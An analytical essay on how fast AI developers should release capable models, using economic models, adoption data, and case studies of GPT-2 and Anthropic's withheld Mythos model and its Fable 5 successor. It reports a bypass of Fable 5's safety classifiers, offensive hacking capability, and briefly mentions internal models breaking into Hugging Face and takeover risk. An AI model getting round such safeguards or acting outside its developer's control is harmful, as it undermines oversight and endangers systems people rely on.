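Economists debated similar choices when governments opened their markets to foreign trade and when Eastern Europe moved from central planning to markets. Michael Mussa argued in 1982 that expensive adjustment is not, by itself, a reason to reform slowly. Suppose the cost of moving capital between industries rises more than proportionally with the speed of the move, like the squared harm above. If the owners bear these costs themselves and foresee what is coming, they will spread out their moves even after an overnight change in policy, and a gradual reform would only give them less reason to start.

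This is a good argument against rationing releases to protect businesses that might adopt AI too hastily, since they mostly bear the consequences of their own mistakes. It doesn't apply to a hospital whose attackers have a new model, because the hospital did not choose the pace and cannot spread out the attacks.

Workers may be in a similar position. In Levy Yeyati's model, automation eventually displaces a fixed share of workers, and only the speed varies. The displaced workers wait to retrain. If many arrive at once, some lose hope of finding work and leave the labour force permanently, at a rate that rises with the number arriving relative to the number who complete retraining. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so the number displaced per year peaks at

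peak displacement = (share eventually displaced) × (adoption speed) / 4

Doubling the speed of adoption doubles the peak length of the queue of displaced workers, although the total number displaced stays the same. Levy Yeyati finds that firms choose a faster speed than is best for society, because no firm takes into account how it lengthens the queue for everyone else. Better retraining raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati recommends expanding retraining and then letting adoption accelerate.

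This is the closest formal counterpart to the backlog model, but the extra harm from speed comes from how workers behave instead of from an arbitrary squared term. It still depends on an assumption about how readily workers give up, and it leaves out productivity gains that might create demand for them elsewhere. More importantly, it concerns how quickly firms adopt AI. A company could release a very capable model in one day, and firms might still take ten years to reorganise around it.

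There is also a political reason to go step by step. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that chooses the speed and order of reforms without knowing how well they will turn out or who will gain. Gradual packages can be easier to start, and a well-chosen first reform builds support for the next. Gradualism can also encourage investment, since investors have less to gain by waiting to see what happens. Similarly, people who have used weaker AI models may support sensible rules for stronger ones. But in the paper a single government plans the whole sequence, whereas several competing companies decide when to release AI models, and none of them controls the order.

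Economic research does not always favour gradual change. *Firm Restructuring and the Optimal Speed of Trade Reform* (1997) argues that high short-term restructuring costs might justify a "big bang". Fixed costs could have this effect. Suppose each release, whatever its size, forces organisations to retest their systems and retrain their staff at a cost of F. Four small releases then cost 3F more than one large release. In the backlog model at half absorption, the small releases cause 93 fewer units of harm, so they stop being worthwhile once F exceeds 31. A hospital that must recertify its software after every new model may reasonably prefer one large change to four small ones.

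### Small steps as a way to learn

The backlog model assumes that everyone knows how harmful the capability is, but in practice nobody does. Small steps may also reveal a danger while there is still time to stop.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study an economy whose industries can switch to a new, faster-growing technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming, so it should let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others later.

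Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. If the disaster happened, half of the industries that had switched would be unable to go back, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8%, almost 60. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the potential damage grows with its abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the gains still to come.

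In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, damage is proportional to capability, so large steps do no disproportionate harm. Gradual adoption is still best because it keeps open the option of stopping. But they also assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Society would learn just as much if the technology stayed in a laboratory, so the model supports slow adoption but not early release. They acknowledge that real-world use might speed up learning or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

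*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that assumption. In its model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, for example, that full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 4 if it proves harmful, that the chance of harm is 35%, and that the second of two periods counts 0.9 as much as the first. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 65% chance that it is safe and people can keep using it, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 1, or about 0.59. This gain exceeds the expected loss in the first period, so adopting the technology in that period is worthwhile.

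Learning through release works only if people can stop using the technology. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice with these numbers is not to adopt at all. If the chance of harm is only 20%, the best choice is partial adoption of about 69% in the first period, followed by full adoption if no harm appears. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so the argument for learning through release is much stronger for hosted models. Gans also mainly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument does not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

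Some failures show up only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have. These cases are evidence for Gans's assumption over Acemoglu and Lensman's. But a trial in a few hospitals, or a few thousand people chatting for an afternoon, could have exposed the same faults, so the cases don't show that finding them required a public release.

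In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology it cannot scale back. The firm either ignores part of the harm to others or gains more than its share of the benefits. The model allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. A regulator who doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants can secure the best worst-case outcome with an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, adjusted as new evidence arrives. They add that going slowly allows time to develop laws, institutions and vaccines, and that harm may be harder to mitigate once a technology is at a larger scale.

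The speed limit is the most direct formal support for small steps, but releasing often may not be enough to satisfy it, because "scale" here can mean development as well as deployment. A company that releases modest models on a regular schedule while building much stronger ones for its own use has limited only what the public sees.

### Release does not ensure absorption

Small steps reduce harm only if people adjust between them. OpenAI's January 2026 report on the adoption gap contains evidence that many people don't adjust, even when they have access to the models.

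The sevenfold difference in that report is between ChatGPT users at the 95th percentile and the median user, both on the same paid Plus plan. OpenAI measured how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working through a problem. Heavy users used almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many in total as the typical Plus user, even without counting the programming tools many of them use. Among paying business customers, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

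OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the upper limit of what the models can do. It compares some users with others, so if a new model were twice as capable and everyone used twice as many tokens, the ratio would still be seven, although the gap between ordinary use and the model's full abilities might have grown. Using more tokens also doesn't always mean using a model well, since someone who needs a recipe has no reason to make it think for ten minutes. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning on this measure, ahead of many richer countries, but OpenAI acknowledges a problem with comparing countries this way. A subscription of $20 a month is a larger expense in a poorer country, so the people who pay for it there are probably unusually keen.

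#### The sales objection

The claim that the world uses too little AI is also a sales pitch. George Osborne published the report on the day OpenAI announced an expansion of its programme for governments, and the report offers them AI for schools, health services, cybersecurity and disaster response. In its essay of the same month, OpenAI equates seven times more "thinking power" with seven times more computing power and proposes wider access to computing as part of the remedy. By that definition, customers close the gap by using more of OpenAI's products.

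heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes this criticism and adds that the people who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. It also points out that the figures do not establish that heavier use makes a company or a country more productive. A later OpenAI report, on businesses, leaves the same doubt. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, it found no significant link between revenue per employee and the intensity of AI use once the researchers controlled for other factors. The revenue figures dated from before the employees started using ChatGPT, however, so they could not have revealed a gain from it. The null result is weak evidence that AI fails to pay, and the report is no evidence that it succeeds. Two of the five authors were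 academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

A commercial motive doesn't make the adoption gap imaginary, but it is a reason to prefer figures from people who do not sell AI.

#### What independent figures show

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of a representative sample of businesses, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

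Much of the apparent jump in these figures from the year before comes from a change in the survey question. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share had risen from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. At that time the question covered AI used in producing goods or services. From November 2025 it covered AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a shop that used a chatbot only for its accounts now counted.

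The unit of measurement matters as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026, but at 32% when it weights firms by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Presumably, some of them had employers that had not adopted AI.

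Firms seem to adopt AI on their own schedules rather than when new models come out. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual adoption at the end of June was in line with that. AI companies released several stronger models during those months. If each release had set off a rush of adoption, it should have exceeded what firms had planned, though one accurate forecast is weak evidence.

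For comparison with the backlog model, suppose that adoption rose from 17% to 20% of firms, the full range in the Census data, in just under five months. About one in 28 of the firms without AI would then have adopted it. If firms absorb AI at roughly that rate, they belong near the bottom row of the table, where releasing in small steps makes little difference. But adoption is only a rough measure of absorption, because some firms have no use for AI and others may have adjusted to their competitors' use of it without adopting it themselves.

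#### The speed limits of diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption is normal. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. People can download a new product on the day it appears, but changing their habits and workflows takes much longer. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until almost 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

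Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of repeated improvement, because developers could not safely put a half-finished system on every road to collect data. Much knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each company, has to work out its own uses for the technology.

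They conclude that sudden economic effects are implausible even if AI methods improve suddenly. If they are right, the argument about shocks is much weaker for employment. A company could release a year's progress in one day, and employers would still spread the consequences over many years, much as Mussa's owners of capital do. The evidence for this conclusion comes largely from older technologies and weaker models, and an AI system that could reorganise a business by itself might remove some of the delays. There is little sign of that so far in the Census figures for 2026.

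Slow diffusion increases the harm from misuse, because attackers can adopt a new model faster than defenders. A hospital has to change its systems, train its staff and satisfy regulators before it can defend itself with the model, but a criminal can use the same model to break into the hospital's computers without doing any of this. Attackers can therefore exploit a large release within days, while defenders take months to catch up. Harm can also occur before a release, as it did when models that were still internal broke into Hugging Face.

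## Planned release after a delay: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

The simplest test of the argument is a model that its developer deliberately withheld and later released when it chose. OpenAI did this with the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Neither release caused an obvious shock, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to cause one, and by October 2026 Anthropic had still not released to the general public the part of Mythos that worried it most.

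### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could turn an opening sentence into several paragraphs of passable prose, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It therefore published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

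During those months OpenAI watched for misuse of the smaller versions and gave several research institutions the larger ones to study. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more believable than the previous version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but didn't consider it reliable enough to use alone. It saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the published versions, so it released the full model, and no large increase in automated propaganda followed.

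The calm after the full release in November fits almost any view of withholding. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but defends the original caution as reasonable. If the model was harmless, a full release in February would have been just as uneventful, so the calm can't show that the delay achieved anything. It can't show that the delay was a mistake either, because OpenAI learned how little there was to fear partly by waiting. Both OpenAI's later talk of "outsized caution" and Miles Brundage's defence of the staged release are compatible with the uneventful outcome.

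OpenAI released GPT-2 in small steps rather than one large late one, which is the approach the overhang argument supports. The smallest version was public from the first day, though thezvi describes GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI at first did not release at all. Each later version was only two to three times the size of the last. OpenAI didn't fully control the timing, because in August two researchers from Brown University published their own model the same size as the full GPT-2.

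### Mythos from first use to a public version

Mythos Preview is a harder case because the model was strong enough to do damage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version became available to the company's staff on 24 February. Early signs of the model's strength had worried Anthropic, so it first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Testing then showed that Mythos could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model, Anthropic announced Mythos and said that the model would not be made generally available.

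Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos from public release because the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so broad access could speed up attacks. It did not claim that a public release would have risked a catastrophe. In the system card, Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as low. It also expects, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if the model became generally available. A footnote adds that the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

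Instead of releasing Claude Mythos publicly, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, for security work only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says the aim was to give defenders "a head start". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more organisations, from fields such as power, water and healthcare. It also said that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

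On 9 June, seven days after it last said the safeguards were missing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) helps explain this. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. It also accepted much cruder safeguards than it would have liked. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, to block requests that look like hacking, and Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. On 2 June it had described the challenge as making safeguards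 both strong and precise, but it largely gave up on precision to make Fable 5's safeguards strong.

Fable 5 stayed public for three days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

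Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in presenting the bypass as trivial.

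| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both after the US export-control order |
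| 26 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

By Anthropic's dates, customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. After Mythos Preview was first used internally, the public waited 15 weeks for a model of its class, or about 18 weeks if counted to Fable 5's lasting return.

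### Whether Mythos ever came out

Some weeks after Fable 5 appeared, AI Futures Notes still described Mythos as unreleased after four months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had called Fable 5 a version of Mythos. Both descriptions are defensible. Mythos Preview itself never became public, but the public did receive a successor, since Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. The public configuration also lacks the abilities that made Mythos famous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for example in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

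The hidden gap therefore differs by type of task. For programming, office work and much scientific research, it narrowed sharply on 9 June. For hacking, Anthropic's public customers still had only Opus 4.8, although by then GPT-5.5 performed similarly to Mythos on cyberattack tests. Anthropic widened access somewhat in October. According to the current version of its *Project Glasswing* (2026), security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks, and the original Glasswing partners have moved into one of these levels. All other users still get the blocked version.

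Anthropic waited until it could separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, and released only the rest. The public therefore did not suddenly gain a hacking model far better than society had prepared for, which is the event that should cause a shock if the argument is right. Even in other areas, the June step was smaller than the length of the delay suggests, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while it withheld Mythos. The public moved up to Fable 5 from Opus 4.8, not from Opus 4.6, which was the best public Claude model when Mythos first went into internal use.

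### What defenders found and fixed

The delay gave selected defenders time with the model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, states that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them this severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Anthropic gave no total for the flaws its partners had fixed, so outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla was typical.

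Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Outside security firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw, and Anthropic reports the confirmed ones to the maintainers. By 22 May, the firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

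*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the May figures for reports and patches. The live dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same counts for 2 November and now includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
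| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so in terms of the backlog model, flaws arrived about seven times as fast as maintainers could absorb them. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the flaws already reported.

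These counts are imperfect in both directions. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check, so some are probably wrong. But a patch protects nobody until users install it. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, while Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports after such a check. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may therefore still have been waiting for Anthropic to report them, although other people may already have reported some.

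Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it would leave out those that were taking longer to fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) audited the project's records nearly five months after it began. The audit was for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities. The dashboard then showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. In an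 earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

Such overlaps matter to the case for secrecy because if other researchers can find the same flaws on their own, attackers may be able to as well, and a flaw waiting in a queue gives them time before the maintainer learns of it. Garrity still regards models like Claude as very valuable for finding flaws, but he complains that Anthropic's records are inconsistent.

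Anthropic released Fable 5 in June without waiting for society to absorb the capability, and the model's safety depended mainly on its classifiers. Repairs can't have made the release safe. Eighteen days before it, maintainers had patched fewer than a hundred of the reported open-source flaws. Partners had been using Mythos for only 63 days, while software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

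### Should Anthropic have released Mythos at once?

The case for waiting is that attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, in The Indian Express, explains that AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within hours. Even the quicker repairs of flaws Mythos found took about two weeks. If Anthropic had released Mythos without safeguards in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching on the same day, and attackers would have needed only one unfixed flaw. thezvi expects this would have caused chaos, with zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software available to anyone who paid. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the best evidence that a head start had practical value.

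The head start was also likely to be short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. ARI, a policy group, expected several companies to catch up within weeks or months. It described the decision to withhold the model as responsible but was troubled that the decision was voluntary, because the next developer in Anthropic's position could choose differently.

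AI Futures Notes argues instead that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The post accepts that delay reduces misuse in the near term, but says the effect over the next one to five years is unclear and that delay probably increases misuse in the long run. It considers the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos quite low, and therefore sees little risk to weigh against the benefits of release.

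Anthropic would agree with much of this, since it rated the catastrophic risk as low. But it wanted to prevent a wave of break-ins at banks, hospitals and software companies, which could do severe damage without threatening civilisation, while AI Futures Notes focuses mostly on the risk of a takeover. Both could be right, since the delay may have prevented break-ins and also left people less prepared for later, stronger models, especially as Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos throughout.

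A more practical argument for release is that restricted access leaves out most defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. By June, Glasswing had chosen about 200 organisations. A public release would have reached many more, but it isn't clear how much that would have helped open-source software, because people were already finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

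Companies that maintain their own code are in a better position. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool, its business customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker but public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the reported open-source flaws by then. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws its customers patched, but they suggest that wide access is most useful to people who can also fix the flaws. The customers' patches also show that defenders could do a good deal without Mythos.

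The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, adding that Anthropic has withheld the data needed to judge its claims. If he is right, the dispute matters much less, because attackers already had comparable tools and the delay neither protected nor harmed the public very much. The test results are mixed evidence against him. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, but this measures skill in carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Mozilla's tenfold increase is only suggestive, because the two searches covered different versions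 of Firefox and may have involved different amounts of effort.

With Fable 5, Anthropic showed that it could block Mythos's hacking abilities and release the others, so it had an option besides withholding the model or releasing it unprotected. The strongest criticism is therefore about when it did that work. The company knew about the model's skill at hacking by early April at the latest, but it doubled the safeguards team only in the month before the June launch. If it had done so in March or April, the public might have had the other abilities several weeks earlier at little extra risk. But the safeguards may have needed those months of research regardless of the team's size, and Anthropic hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell.

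### What a shock would have looked like

If the delay had made Fable 5's release more dangerous, the first sign would probably have been a rush of break-ins within days or weeks of 9 June or 1 July. Attackers would have used flaws that earlier public models could not find to hit more organisations at once than security firms could help. Outside computer security, the signs might have been sudden layoffs or emergency legislation. No such rush of break-ins appears to have followed. When Anthropic suspended the model, it had heard of no bypass that had led to harm, although this covers only the first three days. At the end of June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities.

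The strongest early reaction came in April, while Anthropic was withholding the model. According to ARI, senior US financial officials called in the heads of major banks within days of the announcement to discuss what Mythos meant for their security. Information about the model was enough to prompt the meeting before the public had access.

Serious disruption did come in the autumn, but from a different source. In October, researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web. Some operators, including governments in Europe, took their websites offline because they did not think they could install the fix before they were attacked. In NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth warned of a "vulnpocalypse" after failures at Microsoft, the US aviation authority, major banks and the National Security Agency (NSA)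 between 12 and 17 November. She suspected that the rush to install fixes was breaking systems, but acknowledged that she had heard nothing to contradict the official explanation that faulty updates caused most of the failures.

Only the NSA's failure has a publicly confirmed link to AI, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy AI assistance. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. None of these accounts connects the failures to Fable 5 or identifies Mythos as the model that found the flaws. If the link is real, though, giving defenders a head start has a drawback. Finding thousands of flaws at once creates thousands of urgent repairs, and hurried repairs can disrupt services even without an attack.

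It is also uncertain whether the discoveries have led to more successful attacks. In The Indian Express, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, argues that AI models tend to find exotic bugs that criminals would struggle to use. Others quoted there expect years of constant emergencies. Epoch AI has tracked a spike in reports of severe flaws at 21 prominent organisations, several of which are Glasswing partners, but these counts can't show whether successful attacks have increased. A rise in reports could mean that software has become more exposed or that its makers are fixing more of its flaws. The count also leaves out flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed.

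The calm after Fable 5's release has several possible explanations. Partners may have fixed the most dangerous flaws in time, the classifiers may have kept users from accessing the hacking abilities, or Mythos may never have been as dangerous as Anthropic thought. Any of these would have led to roughly the same events that summer. Comparing break-ins at Glasswing partners with those at other organisations would only help a little in distinguishing them, because Anthropic chose partners whose software is unusually important, and such organisations are likely to be attractive targets with large security teams. A comparison with an equally capable model that reached the public on a different schedule, with weaker safeguards or none, would be more useful.

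## Rival catch-up, leaks and theft

Anthropic decided when the public would get a version of Mythos and which abilities to leave out. A developer can no longer make those choices if a rival builds an equally capable model, or if someone leaks or steals the withheld one. The third step of the argument, that withheld capability gets out anyway, depends mostly on cases like these.

The exclusivity period lasts until someone other than the developer and its chosen partners can do what the withheld model does. It can end in several ways, which differ in who benefits first and whether anyone can undo the damage.

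| Route | What sets the date | Who gets the capability first | Warning | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's release | The rival's budget, methods and release decisions | The rival, then its customers | Often weeks or months | Yes if the rival hosts the model, no if it publishes the weights |
| Leaked access | Security at the developer and its contractors | Whoever finds the way in | Usually none | Yes, once the developer notices |
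| Leaked or stolen weights | Security, and the thief's skill | The thief, or everyone if the thief posts them | Usually none | No |
| Model acts outside the company | How the company tests and contains the model | Nobody, though outsiders suffer the effects | None | The company can stop the model |

### How falling costs help rivals

The first company to reach a new capability usually pays the most for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why later companies pay less. Chips do more calculations per dollar every year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to get the same result. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic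 claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Suppose the cost of a fixed capability halves every H months. A rival that can spend only 1/R of what the first developer spent then has to wait for log2(R) halvings:

waiting time = H × log2(R)

Pilz and colleagues report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a rival with half the first developer's budget would wait about six and a half months to catch up, one with a tenth about 22 months, and one with a hundredth more than three and a half years. The fall in ImageNet costs implies almost the same halving time, and Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies about seven months. All of these figures are old,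 so the calculation is better for comparing rivals than for predicting when one will match a 2026 model.

The same improvements let the leading company train a better model with its own budget. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering new abilities first, even as older abilities spread. A withheld model can stop being exclusive without the hidden gap narrowing, because the company has built a better model in the meantime. The gap closes only if extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later leaders had little left to gain.

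Rivals take longer to catch up when a developer keeps its methods secret, because they have to rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

#### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that falling costs make it harder to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, than to control the frontier, meaning whatever the best model is at the time. Governments can keep track of the few companies at the frontier because the best models need enormous computing clusters. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and often within a couple of years it needs only a good gaming chip instead of a world-class cluster. Toner compares this to a world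 in which bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but the bad actors cannot do it yet:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

A society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting the capability sooner. Toner approves of the usual delay of months or years between a private frontier model and an openly available equivalent.

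Toner accepts the third step of the overhang argument but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If a capability is certain to spread, the months before it does are valuable, as long as people outside the company know it is coming. A company that withholds a model and tells nobody wastes those months. Toner concedes that this buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, if critical infrastructure turns out to be very hard to secure, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that have already spread much better at hacking.

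### GPT-5.5 caught up in weeks

Falling training costs are little help in predicting when a rival as rich as the leader will catch up. OpenAI could afford to train a model like Mythos at the same time as Anthropic, so the wait for a rival model depended on the two companies' research and schedules.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that allows a direct comparison. The model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. By May, GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous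 AI cyber capability advancing?*

OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 on 23 April, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos and 16 days after Anthropic announced it. On this test, exclusivity lasted at most 58 days, since OpenAI must have had GPT‑5.5 internally before releasing it. Anthropic had expected many companies to catch up within six to 12 months. That forecast could still have been right about most companies, but exclusivity ends when the first rival catches up.

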